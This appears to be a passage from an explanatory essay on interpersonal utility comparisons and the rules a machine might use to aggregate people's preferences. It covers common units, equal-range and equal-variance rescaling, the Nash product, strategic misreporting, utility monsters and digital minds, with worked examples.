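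Robbins kept making comparisons himself, but he described them as "more like judgments of value" than judgments of fact (quoted in Hammond 2012, *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*). In his comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins 1997, first published in 1938), he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". The implications are large for a machine that adds utilities, because without comparisons it can rank P above R but can't choose between P and Q. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, agrees with Harsanyi and others that rational ethics would have little or no substantive content if nobody could sensibly compare utilities.

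### What different comparisons allow

Sen pointed out in 1970 that utilities can be comparable in several senses. One can compare levels ("Ann is better off in P than Ben is in S") or differences ("Ann gains more from the move than Ben loses"). He defined each kind of comparability by which changes to the utility numbers preserve the information in them. A rule for collective choice must then give the same ranking before and after any such change.

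*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) reviews which rules remain possible when they must also meet Arrow's conditions: the rule works for all possible utility functions, respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and ranks any two options using only people's utilities for those two. The table assumes that the rule treats everyone alike.

| What is comparable | Changes that lose no information | Rules that remain |
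|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate change of zero and unit for each agent | None |
| Levels | The same increasing change for everyone | Look at one position, such as the worst off |
| Differences | The same multiplier for everyone, and any constant for each agent | The sum |
| Levels and differences | The same multiplier and constant for everyone | The sum, the worst-off rule and some mixtures |

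Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities still fall under the first row. The size of Ben's gain from R to S is meaningful only relative to another of his gains, such as the one from S to Q. That comparison involves a third option, Q, and under Arrow's conditions the rule can't use information about Q when it ranks R and S.

The sum rule needs comparable differences but not comparable levels. Adding 100 to each of Ben's numbers doesn't change the order of the totals, but the worst-off rule, which used to pick S, now depends only on Ann's numbers and ties P with R. If we instead replace the original numbers 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10 with 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10 wherever they occur, who is better off than whom stays the same, so the worst-off rule still picks S. But the totals for P, Q, R and S become 11, 10, 10 and 14, so the sum rule now picks S too. A machine that had information only about who was better off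 than whom would therefore have no basis for adding.

Even comparing both levels and differences of utility doesn't show whether everyone is destitute or rich, because adding the same constant to everyone's utility changes none of the comparisons. A rule that uses only these comparisons cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. In Roberts's example, a rule that treats utilities of 10 and 10 as exactly as good as 8 and 14 must also treat them as exactly as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18. One such rule gives a weight of two thirds to the average utility and one third to the utility of the worst-off person.

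List also considers comparisons with a shared zero, such as a dividing line between pleasure and pain. Knowing who is above and who is below that line is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but not enough to add utilities.

Designers can't make utilities comparable by asking everyone to use the same scale. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, apply the classification to an artificial agent that might set taxes and public spending. They assume that people report utilities between a fixed minimum and maximum, and note that this does not imply comparability. For example, Ann and Ben may both report 10 even though their utilities are very different.

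### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi's impartial observer compares people's utilities through extended preferences, such as a preference for being Ann in situation P, with Ann's tastes, over being Ben in situation Q, with Ben's tastes. Arrow later discussed a similar idea, which he called "extended sympathy".

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks who is meant to hold the preference for being one person rather than another. A bystander might prefer to be Jill rather than Ira because Jill is nobler, even though Ira is better off. A bystander who prefers to be Ira because he seems better off is basing that preference on a comparison already made.

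Harsanyi's version avoids personal bias by having the observer take on Ira's preferences and then Jill's. The observer must still work out which set of preferences the world satisfies better. A complete psychology wouldn't help the observer do this. Suppose a function V(r, x) correctly predicts how a person with traits r ranks every option x. Multiplying V by a positive number that depends on r leaves these predictions unchanged but changes the comparisons between people with different traits. Hausman similarly objects that we have rough laws about what causes people's preferences, but no evidence for laws that connect those preferences to an impersonal measure.

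Imagination may still help someone understand what P would mean for Ann and Q for Ben. It can help an observer notice that he has underestimated a loss because he wouldn't mind it himself, but it doesn't determine how many units of Ben's utility equal one unit of Ann's.

Hausman thinks the comparison has a definite answer if utility means only how far the world satisfies someone's preferences. A person at the top of their ranking then has everything they want, so nobody could be more satisfied, and all people at the bottom are equally unsatisfied. If each person's utility function is bounded, these two points fix the scale and lead to one of the rescaling rules that designers use. The ranking has to cover everything the person has conceived of, so Ben's 10 for Q would be his maximum only if he could imagine nothing better.

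Hausman doesn't recommend this as a measure of wellbeing. People who get equally far up their preference rankings often don't seem equally well off, and he takes this as a reason to reject the view that wellbeing is preference satisfaction. A designer who wants only to satisfy preferences could accept his way of comparing them without making any claim about wellbeing.

### Comparisons as ethical choices

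If comparisons are value judgements, as Robbins thought, one can openly build a theory on them. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) defines a person's welfare as the function whose expected value we ought to maximise when a decision affects only that person. Whether this function depends on the person's tastes or happiness is an ethical question.

Statements comparing two people's welfare then describe what society should choose. "Ann gains more than Ben loses" means that we should accept Ben's loss for Ann's gain. Comparing welfare levels means judging which kind of person it would be better to create, and the ratio between levels is the number of people of one kind who are worth one of another. If Ann's welfare in situation S is 2 and Ben's is 6, adding one person like Ben there is worth as much as adding three like Ann. Adding a person becomes desirable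 when their welfare rises above zero. Hammond describes such comparisons as preferences for different kinds of people, such as the healthy over the sick. He stresses that this preference represents what society gains by healing the sick, so it does not mean neglecting them.

A designer could use this approach to get a weight from a single judgement. Suppose the designer accepts the utility functions in the table as measures of welfare, and judges that taking Ann from her worst option to her best matters exactly as much as taking Ben from R to S. Ann's improvement is 10 units and Ben's is 6, so each of Ben's units must count 10/6 times as much as one of Ann's. The totals are then about 11.7 for P, 16.7 for Q, 10 for R and 12 for S, so the machine picks Q. Anyone who accepts the judgement but prefers P has to reject something else, such as one of the utility functions or the sum rule.

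The theory therefore makes ethical choices consistent without determining what they should be. If "Ann's gain is larger" just means that we should choose P over Q, it can't also be the reason for choosing P. Hammond acknowledges this limitation. His theory leaves only one way to combine welfares, but all the indeterminacy is now in the welfare functions.

### Intensity of experience and money

Bentham would have said that comparing utilities means comparing how good or bad experiences feel, and many people think there is a fact about this even if no one can measure it. Ng (1997) argues that economists were right to prefer objective concepts like choice where those are sufficient, but that they went too far and left economics unable to tackle many important problems. The online chapter *Welfare Economics* similarly treats happiness as more basic than behaviour or revealed preferences. On this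 view, Robbins showed at most that it is hard to know how intensely people feel things.

Measuring intensity requires the kind of link that List describes, such as an assumption that equal neural responses mean equally strong feelings. This assumption is reasonable for two people with similar brains and psychology, but it has less support when the agents include fish or language models. A measure of experience also leaves out preferences about things people never experience, such as what happens after their deaths.

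Money is much easier to observe. If Ann would pay 300 dollars to have P instead of Q and Ben would pay 200 dollars for the reverse, Ann could compensate Ben for his loss and still come out ahead. Economists would call a change from Q to P a potential Pareto improvement. Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, points out that unless Ann actually pays Ben, she gains and he loses, so calling the change an improvement requires an interpersonal comparison. Ann may also offer more only because she is richer. Adding up dollars would then favour her for the same reason that Negishi weights favour rich regions.

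### A common unit

Arrow once said of utilities, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) try to provide something to add, using only people's preferences and a unit that exists outside their minds.

They start with people who have preferences over bundles of two goods, which we can call bread and wine. Each person's utility is

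uᵢ(bread, wine) = bread + vᵢ(wine)

The function vᵢ can differ from person to person, but an extra loaf adds 1 to everyone's utility, however much they already have. If Ann would give up 3 loaves for a bottle of wine and Ben would give up 5, the bottle adds 3 to her utility and 5 to his. The difference of 2 is meaningful because it equals the value of two loaves to either of them.

Most preferences don't have this simple form, so Caradonna and Raines replace the loaf with a family of transformations of the whole social state. Write φₜ(x) for the state we get by adding t units to state x. Adding nothing must leave the state as it was, and adding t units and then s more must be the same as adding t + s at once. The family is a common unit if

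uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every agent i, every state x and every amount t that it is possible to add. The transformations needn't involve a physical good. They might increase all quantities in the same proportion, or shift probability from one set of outcomes to another.

Choosing a unit that suits everyone's preferences fixes each person's utility function except for its zero, which doesn't affect how the sum ranks options. Caradonna and Raines also prove that a planner must then maximise the unweighted sum if the planner meets four conditions: it treats everyone alike, never ranks an option at or above one that Pareto-dominates it, ranks two states only by people's utilities in those states, and uses only comparisons of utility differences.

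Under a mild regularity condition, a given set of smooth utility functions has a common unit exactly when every state allows some small change that raises all the utilities at the same rate. Equivalently, at every state, no combination of the functions' gradients (how fast each utility rises in each direction) with coefficients that add up to 1 equals zero. This condition can fail because of the numbers we chose to represent preferences. For example, if two people have identical preferences but one utility function is the square of the other, some states allow no change that raises both functions at the same rate.

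The method can also fail because of the preferences themselves. If there is a state from which no change would be welcome to everyone, no choice of utility functions will produce a common unit. For example, if Q and R are the only outcomes for the patients who both need the only available kidney, any shift of probability towards one patient harms the other, so nothing can serve as a unit. The method therefore gives no answer in cases of pure conflict, where a designer might most want one.

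Measuring utility in money can fail the test too. Caradonna and Raines describe three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2 that spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their income on the first of two goods. The government can raise the same small amount of revenue by taxing either good. A common way to measure the losses converts each household's utility into the income it would need to reach that utility at fixed reference prices. By that measure, taxing the first good costs the households 1.55 in total and taxing the second costs 1.31, so the second tax looks better. About three quarters of the loss from the first tax falls on the richest household.

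These money measures have no common unit. Taking the logarithm of each household's measure provides one, because a given proportional increase in all of a household's consumption then adds the same amount to its utility, whatever its income. The totals become 0.65 for the first tax and 0.88 for the second, which reverses the ranking. The proportional unit also has ethical consequences, since it counts a 1 per cent loss of consumption equally for rich and poor.

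### Three rules and their units

Ann and Ben's four options have common units if we include lotteries over them. One possible unit is the move from S to a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of P and a 70 per cent chance of Q, which both agents prefer to S. This move adds 1 to Ann's expected utility and 1.3 to Ben's, so we divide Ben's utilities by 1.3 to make it add 1 for both. P then scores about 10.8 and Q about 7.7.

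If the mixture is 40 per cent P and 60 per cent Q, a complete shift adds 2 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben. We therefore divide Ann's utilities by 2 and Ben's by 0.4, which gives the larger multiplier to the person who benefits less from the shift. P then scores 7.5 and Q scores 25. Both shifts meet the definition of a common unit, but the machine picks P with the first and Q with the second.

Shifts like these always lead to a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem leaves the weights open, and Caradonna and Raines trace this to the free choice of shift. If everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, as people do about the largest and smallest of several money prizes, the shift can move probability directly from the worst to the best. Using this shift as the unit gives relative utilitarianism, which rescales everyone's utilities to the same range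 before adding them.

The Nash product comes from a different kind of unit, a shift in a lottery away from the worst outcome. Suppose outcome Z gives Ann and Ben 0 each. An even chance of S or Z gives them expected utilities of 1 and 3, while S for certain gives them 2 and 6. Moving from the first lottery to the second doubles both expected utilities, so their logarithms rise by the same amount. The comparable utilities are therefore the logarithms of expected gains over Z, and adding them ranks lotteries in the same order as the Nash product, which multiplies the gains.

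This sum differs from the one in Harsanyi's theorem. A fair toss between Q and R gives Ann and Ben an expected 5 each, for a product of 25, while Q and R each have a product of 0. A machine that used this unit would rank the toss above both of its outcomes, as Diamond wanted, and so would violate Independence.

For groups with sufficiently varied preferences over lotteries, Caradonna and Raines prove that the only common units are shifts, movements away from the worst outcome, and combinations of the two. The combinations lead to adding a constant to each person's expected utility, taking the logarithm, and summing the results. The proof rules out most ways of assigning numbers to people's preferences, such as adding the squares of their expected utilities. But several units usually remain, and they say that choosing among them requires further economic or ethical considerations.

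They also aren't meant to measure what anyone feels. Their units depend only on people's preferences, so if Ben felt everything a thousand times as strongly as Ann but his preferences were unchanged, the available units and the totals they give would be the same.

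## What do the rules for rescaling utilities decide?

Designers who cannot establish how a unit of Ann's utility compares with a unit of Ben's can still treat the two utility functions alike. A rescaling rule gives every utility function a new zero and unit by the same procedure, so doubling Ben's numbers or multiplying them by 100 beforehand makes no difference. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give several reasons for rescaling in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. A designer may believe that the rescaled numbers show how people's utilities really compare. A designer who thinks the true comparisons are different may still rescale for fairness, for instance to stop a utility monster from deciding every outcome. And someone who agrees with Arrow that such comparisons are meaningless may want a common scale so that people can reach an agreement.

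### Equal range

The simplest rule sets each agent's worst option to 0 and best option to 1:

rᵢ(o) = (uᵢ(o) – worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ – worstᵢ)

The machine then adds the rescaled utilities with equal weights. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. Ann's utilities for P, Q, R and S are 10, 0, 10 and 2, and Ben's are 1, 10, 0 and 6. Both sets already run from 0 to 10, so rescaling only divides them by 10. Without that division, the totals are again 11, 10, 10 and 8, and the machine picks P.

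Under this rule, a move from a person's worst option to their best counts equally for everyone. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main condition it weakens is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on people's preferences between those two. The weakened version lets the ranking take into account how strong those preferences are. To find out whether Ann prefers P to Q more strongly than Ben prefers Q to P, we have to compare both options with others, which Arrow's condition forbids.

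Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example of the problem with Arrow's original condition. One agent values three options at 1, 0 and α, and another values them at 0, 1 and α. Each agent's ranking is the same whether α is 0.01 or 0.99, so Arrow's condition requires the collective ranking to be the same too. But it seems reasonable to rank the third option last if α is 0.01 and first if it is 0.99. Dhillon and Mertens therefore require independence only from redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good for every agent.

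*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal range by a simpler proof, whose main step can be shown with Ann and Ben. Suppose the only options are Q, which is best for Ben and worst for Ann, and R, which is the reverse. A machine that ignores people's names and options' labels must be indifferent between Q and R, because swapping the two people turns one option into the other. Now add P and S. For each person, some lottery over Q and R is exactly as good as P, and another is exactly as good as S, although Ann's lotteries differ from Ben's. The proof assumes that adding options of this kind never changes the ranking of the old ones, so Q and R still tie. By Harsanyi's theorem, the machine maximises a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities. Q and R can tie only if the weights give a move from worst to best the same value for Ann as for Ben.

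### Equal variance

Equal range depends only on an agent's best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this gives too much influence to agents who sort options into two groups. Most of their examples concern one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, a problem with the same structure in which theories replace agents and degrees of belief replace weights. In one, Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives a 1 per cent chance to an absolutist theory that forbids lying. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as those ten billion lives are on the utilitarian one. Sophie then may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her belief in the absolutist theory falls to 0.000001 per cent.

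They propose dividing by the standard deviation instead:

vᵢ(o) = (uᵢ(o) – meanᵢ) / sdᵢ

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Ann's standard deviation is 4.56 and Ben's is 4.02. We can leave out the means, since moving the zero of either scale doesn't change how the options rank. P then scores 10/4.56 + 1/4.02 = 2.44, and Q scores 10/4.02 = 2.49, so the machine picks Q. Ann's utilities lie closer to the ends of her scale than Ben's do to the ends of his, so her standard deviation is larger and her weight is smaller. Her share of the total weight is 46.9 per cent, just below the 47.4 per cent at which P overtakes Q.

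Other measures of spread define other rules. On these four options, P beats Q whenever Ben's spread is more than nine tenths of Ann's:

| What the rule makes equal | Ann | Ben | Machine picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 10 | 10 | P |
| Best minus average | 4.5 | 5.75 | P |
| Average minus worst | 5.5 | 4.25 | Q |
| Standard deviation | 4.56 | 4.02 | Q |
| Average distance from the median | 4.5 | 3.75 | Q |
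| Average difference between two options | 6.33 | 5.83 | P |

In 1970, Sen argued that giving every agent's utilities the same range has no special claim to fairness. He used the example of an alternative rule that sets each agent's worst option to 0 and makes each agent's utilities add up to 1. If all agents have the same number of options, this rule makes the gap between average and worst utility the same for everyone. Aziz (2019) reports in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that computer scientists who study how to divide items among agents often make a similar assumption, called "unit-sum".

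Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge these rules by whether they give everyone "equal say". They reject best minus average and average minus worst because reversing an agent's preferences would change its influence under either rule. They then define equal say precisely in two ways.

One argument for equal variance treats each agent's utilities as a point in a space with one dimension per option. An agent who is indifferent between all options lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal, and has no influence on the result. The argument measures an agent's influence by the distance from that line, which is about 9.1 for Ann and 8.0 for Ben. These distances are proportional to the standard deviations of their utilities, so giving Ann and Ben equal influence means giving their utilities equal variance. This assumes Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the largest gap on any single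 option, the same reasoning leads to equal range, and if it is the sum of the gaps, it leads to equal average distance from the median.

In the other approach, we estimate how much a tiny amount of extra weight would benefit an agent if we knew nothing about what the others want. The extra weight helps only if it reverses the order of two options. The chance of that is proportional to the gap between the agent's utilities for the two options, and the agent gains that same gap when it happens. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared. Adding up the squared gaps over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance of the agent's utilities. If we only wanted every agent to have an equal chance of changing the result, regardless of how much they gained, we would equalise the average gap between two options, and the machine would pick P.

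*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about joint work with the same three philosophers, finds that equal range has the best formal properties. Equal variance, for example, is sensitive to duplicates. If we list Q twice, the standard deviations become 4.63 for Ann and 4.27 for Ben, and P, which had lost to Q, now wins by 2.39 to 2.34. Equal range isn't affected, because a copy can't change anyone's best or worst option.

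One could avoid this by giving each option a probability and letting the two copies of Q share theirs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do use a probability distribution over options, but the post describes a related problem that probabilities don't solve. Suppose a machine will face one of two equally likely situations. In one, it can give Ann 10 or 0, and in the other, it can give Ben 10 or 0. Across the machine's possible policies, Ann's and Ben's expected utilities both have a standard deviation of 2.5. Suppose the machine will also notice, in Ben's situation, whether a document is in blue or black ink. It gains new policies, such as helping Ben only if the ink is blue, and many of these give him a middling expected utility. His standard deviation falls to about 1.8, while both ranges remain 5. Equalizing the variances therefore raises Ben's weight by 41 per cent, although nobody cares about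 the ink.

According to the post, it also isn't clear why the worst possible outcome should matter so much under equal range, and this might invite extortion. A commenter adds, in favour of variance, that a machine with too many policies to list can estimate variance from a random sample, whereas a sample may easily miss the best and worst policies, which set the range.

### The Nash product

A machine can avoid the need for a common unit by multiplying instead of adding. The Nash product is

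score(a) = (EU₁(a) – b₁) × (EU₂(a) – b₂) × …

where EUᵢ(a) is agent i's expected utility from action a and bᵢ is a baseline, such as what the agent would have if the machine did nothing. If Ben's numbers double, every score doubles and the order stays the same. If we add 100 to his numbers, his baseline rises by 100 too and the gains are unchanged.

If each person's baseline is their worst option, both baselines are 0. The products are then 10 for P, 0 for Q and R, and 12 for S, so the machine picks S. No weighted sum can pick S. The product depends on proportional changes, and it rises from P to S because Ann's gain falls to a fifth while Ben's is multiplied by six.

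If the machine can use lotteries, it does better with a 5/9 chance of P and a 4/9 chance of Q, which gives Ann an expected utility of 5.56 and Ben 5, for a product of 27.8. A sum that gives Ann 9/19 of the weight scores P, Q and every lottery over them equally, so it allows this choice but doesn't favour it. The product ranks the lottery above both of its outcomes. As *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* points out, a collective ranking that meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions cannot do this.

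The mathematician John Nash introduced the rule in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. He proved that, when lotteries are available, it is the only rule for two parties that meets four conditions: the result is not dominated, parties in symmetrical positions gain equally, changing the zero or unit of either utility function does not affect the result, and neither does removing options the parties would not have chosen.

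The baseline now affects the choice much as weights do in a sum. Suppose Ann would have 2 and Ben 0 if the machine did nothing. P then scores 8 × 1 = 8 and S scores 0, while Q would leave Ann below her baseline. Without lotteries, the machine picks P. With them, the chance of P rises from 56 to 66 per cent. Ann benefits from her better fallback. This may be reasonable when two parties negotiate over a joint project, but it is harder to defend if Ben's fallback is poor because he is ill or has little money. The product also becomes 0 whenever any agent gains nothing, so one agent in a million can cancel out a benefit to all the others.

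### Options that nobody would choose

Now give the machine a fifth option, T, worth –10 to Ann and 0 to Ben. All four of the other options dominate it, so no sensible machine would choose it. But T is now Ann's worst option, and equal range has to fit her utilities from –10 to 10 onto the scale from 0 to 10:

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, rescaled | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
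| Ben | 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 |

The machine now picks Q instead of P, because T has halved the gaps between Ann's other options and so, in effect, halved her weight. Removing a dominated option can also change the result. If we delete R from the original list, Ben's worst option becomes P, and P and Q tie at 10. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow pointed out this sensitivity in 1951.

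The Nash product has the same problem if the baseline is each agent's worst option. Adding T raises all of Ann's gains by 10. The products become 20 for P, 100 for Q and 72 for S, so the machine switches from S to Q. If the baseline is what happens when the machine does nothing, adding T has no effect. Equal variance already favoured Q, and adding T increases Q's lead.

Unchosen options may still be relevant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* borrows an example from the economist David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x. To see that the extra toy matters little to them, we need to know how they would rank options in which they were the ones who died. Those options may be impossible today, but we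 learn from them how much is at stake for each child.

The machine learns something similar about Ann from T. The gap between P and Q is large compared with the other gaps on the original list, but only half as large as the gap between P and T. Whether this should reduce her weight depends on why T is on the list. If T is there only because someone happened to think of it, reducing her weight looks arbitrary. If the list is meant to cover everything that could reasonably happen to Ann and Ben, T should have been on it from the start.

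The obvious remedy is to fix the list of options in advance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this with rescaling afresh for each decision, and prove that rescaling afresh can make a machine's choices cyclic. When only two options are available, every rescaling rule gives each agent's preferred option the same lead over the other, so the machine follows the majority. Suppose one agent ranks three options Z, Y, X from best to worst, another X, Z, Y, and a third Y, X, Z. When offered these options in pairs, the machine chooses Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z.

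Rescaling for each decision also treats every decision as equally important to everyone. Suppose only Q and S are available, and Ann prefers S by 2 while Ben prefers Q by 4. Rescaling their utilities for this decision alone makes both differences 1, so the options tie. On a scale fixed over all four options, Q has the higher total, 10 to 8.

A fixed list is harder to use, because the machine has to locate its current options among all those it might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they want a standard of right action, not a procedure that people can follow. A machine needs a procedure, though, so its designers would have to approximate the list.

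In some settings, the limits are easy to find. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* considers a monopolist who would charge students 20 dollars and adults 35, or everyone 30 if the law forbids different prices. Economists usually compare such policies by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. A single price reduces the students' surplus from 10,000 to 2,500 dollars and raises the adults' from 61,250 to 80,000, so the total rises. Equal range instead divides each group's surplus by the most it could have, which it would get if the monopolist sold at cost. By that measure, students fall from 0.25 to 0.06 and adults rise from 0.25 to 0.33, so different prices look better if the groups are equally large. The limits here are zero surplus and the surplus from a sale at cost, and neither depends on which policies the government is considering.

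Most machines will not have such clear limits. A designer can get Q by adding an option that is terrible for Ann, or P by adding one that is terrible for Ben. An option worth –990 to Ann would cut her weight to a hundredth of what it was. The same paper criticizes an earlier theory for letting the planner choose the set of relevant outcomes, because the planner could then justify almost any decision. Designers who publish their rescaling rule therefore also need to publish the options they apply it to.

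### Agents who gain by misreporting

Rescaling stops Ben from gaining influence by multiplying all his numbers, but he can still gain by misreporting the gaps between options. Under equal range, if he reports honestly, the rule chooses P, which he values at 1. If he claims that S is as good for him as Q, S scores 2 + 10 = 12 and beats P's 11, so he gets an option he actually values at 6.

Ann can respond by claiming that S is as bad for her as Q. If both exaggerate as much as they can, Ann reports 10, 0, 10 and 0 for the four options, and Ben reports 0, 10, 0 and 10. Every option then scores 10, so the machine can no longer rank P above R, even though P is better.

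The other rules have the same weakness. Under equal variance, the machine picks Q, Ann's worst option. By reporting 3 for S instead of 2, she reduces her standard deviation enough for P to win by 2.53 to 2.49. Under the Nash product without lotteries, she can get P instead of S by reporting 1 for S, which lowers the product for S from 12 to 6. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no rescaling rule that respects the Pareto principle is immune to lying unless one agent dictates the result. The post adds that equal variance resists lying to some extent when agents don't know what the others want. Ann, for example, needs to know Ben's utilities to be sure that reporting 3 for S will help her.

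Ann loses influence under equal range because she dreads T so much, which gives her an incentive to hide that fear. If she says that T is no worse for her than Q, her weight returns to what it was and the machine picks P. But the machine then underestimates how bad T would be for her, which could be dangerous if a later decision involves a risk of T.

### Rescaling in machines

Hibbard's 2014 proposal for learning human values has a section on normalising utility values. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built rescaling into working agents. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and tested them in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems, where saving several people means harming one. The utilities came from moral theories instead of people. Each theory had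 its own reward function and a weight that reflected the designer's confidence in it.

Ecoffet and Lehman wanted to stop a theory from gaining influence just because it measures value in smaller units. Their first solution gives each theory a budget of votes to use for or against actions as the situation develops. They call this Nash voting, after the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. It is unrelated to the Nash product, which multiplies gains. The method led to tactical voting. A theory's whole budget could go towards a slight preference, and a compromise that was no theory's favourite could not win.

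Their second solution is equal variance. In each situation, the agent estimates how much value every action would lead to according to each theory, subtracts the theory's average, and divides by its standard deviation. They calculate the variance over all the situations the agent can meet while following its policy, so a theory can still treat some decisions as more important than others. This makes the calculation circular, because the policy and the weights depend on each other, but the variances stabilized in their experiments. Equal variance prevents tactical voting because the agent works out each theory's preferences itself. An agent that serves people usually has to ask them or watch what they choose, so it lacks this protection. In their tests, irrelevant options affected equal variance more easily than Nash voting.

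Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, applied rescaling to people's own answers. They wanted a policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States that reflects what people want the system to achieve. They asked 26 participants from academic communities to compare pairs of outcomes for the whole system that differed on six objectives: years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance that hearts travel. After about 40 comparisons per person, their program had estimated how much weight each participant gave to each objective.

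The researchers treated each participant's six weights as a vector, scaled all the vectors to the same length, and averaged them. Years of life gained received 37 per cent of the total weight, survival on the waiting list 28 per cent, and distance 4 per cent. They then trained a program to allocate hearts according to these weights and tested it on real records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95 per cent of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the existing policy. Life years gained per donor rose from 4.5 to 10.1, while the average distance hearts travelled rose from 610 to 731 miles. A simple policy that considers only life years reached 92 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the objective with the largest weight.

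Zilberstein and colleagues mention that they could have made each person's weights add up to 1 instead of giving everyone arrows of equal length. Weights that add up to 1 roughly equalize the ranges of people's utilities, while arrows of equal length roughly equalize the variances. Each objective has a score from 0 to 1, so the ranges would be exactly equal if every combination of scores were possible. The variances would be exactly equal if the scores varied independently and by the same amount.

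The choice of rule matters most when some people care about a single objective and others care about many. Suppose one participant cares only about life years and another cares equally about all six objectives. If each participant's weights add up to 1, life years get 58 per cent of the total weight. If the participants' arrows have equal length instead, the second participant has a weight of 0.41 on each objective, or 2.45 altogether, compared with 1 for the first. The share for life years then falls to 41 per cent.

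## What happens when one agent's utility is very large or the sum is infinite?

Rescaling limits how much one agent can change the total, and without it there is no limit. If Ben's utilities were a thousand times larger, the machine would pick Q, even if Ann's were a hundred times larger too.

### The utility monster

In 1974 Nozick turned this into an objection to utilitarianism. If a utility monster always gains more than others lose, the theory seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

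The objection assumes that the monster's gains and everyone else's losses can be measured on a common scale. It also assumes that the monster's gains don't shrink as it receives more, so it gains more from the last loaf of bread than a starving person would. The monster could be the most miserable agent and still receive everything, because the sum rule compares gains with losses, not how well off each agent is.

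Someone who thinks that utilities only describe preferences can reply that the utility monster is incoherent. Choices between lotteries don't show that one agent gains a thousand times as much as another, and under equal-range rescaling no agent can. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, agree that rules designed to give agents equal say mostly exclude superhumanly strong preferences. But they object that such rules may give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind, and that they ignore the emotions we usually use to judge how strongly someone wants something. Anyone who believes, as Bentham did, that pleasure comes in real amounts also can't give this reply.

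The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as ours. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* develops this reply. It seems irrational to trade fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred good years or instant death, so a hundred good years are probably worth less than twice as much as fifty. One explanation is that people can complete the projects that matter most to them in a normal lifespan, and further years add little. If wellbeing has a ceiling of this kind, the creature we picture when we read Nozick has one too. Feeding humanity to it would then lower total wellbeing, so our horror at the idea is not evidence against utilitarianism.

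Chappell argues that suffering has no such limit, because more of it always makes things worse. In one example, a monster cannot die and is in constant agony, and each share of some unclaimed resources could spare either a human a week of mild suffering or the monster a year of torture. Chappell thinks it very plausible that the monster should get everything. The same verdict is less obvious but still defensible if relieving the monster would deprive humanity of its last few years. This monster and Nozick's differ in how well off they are to begin with, so Nozick's example may get its force from the prioritarian idea that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, also finds some kinds of monster probably acceptable and others not.

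Some people will still object to giving one individual everything. Suppose the suffering monster has a wellbeing of –220 and nine other people have –200 each. Each of ten units of aid can relieve 2 points of suffering for the monster or 1 point for anyone else. Giving the monster all ten relieves 20 points, while giving each individual one unit relieves 11. Chappell agrees with the sum rule's result here, because the monster both needs the aid more and gains more from it.

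### Digital minds and copies

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being with superhuman efficiency at turning resources into wellbeing, and they argue that digital minds could become one in several ways. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Faster hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Designers could also give digital minds preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

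If a mind with that wish is already on the machine's list, the wish adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot affect the choice. But if the machine can create such minds, and their utility counts as positive, each new one raises the total. Creating millions of them may then score higher than helping Ann or Ben.

Human-sized minds probably aren't the most efficient at turning resources into welfare, and Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if they were. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the highest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, the highest total comes from a few giant ones.

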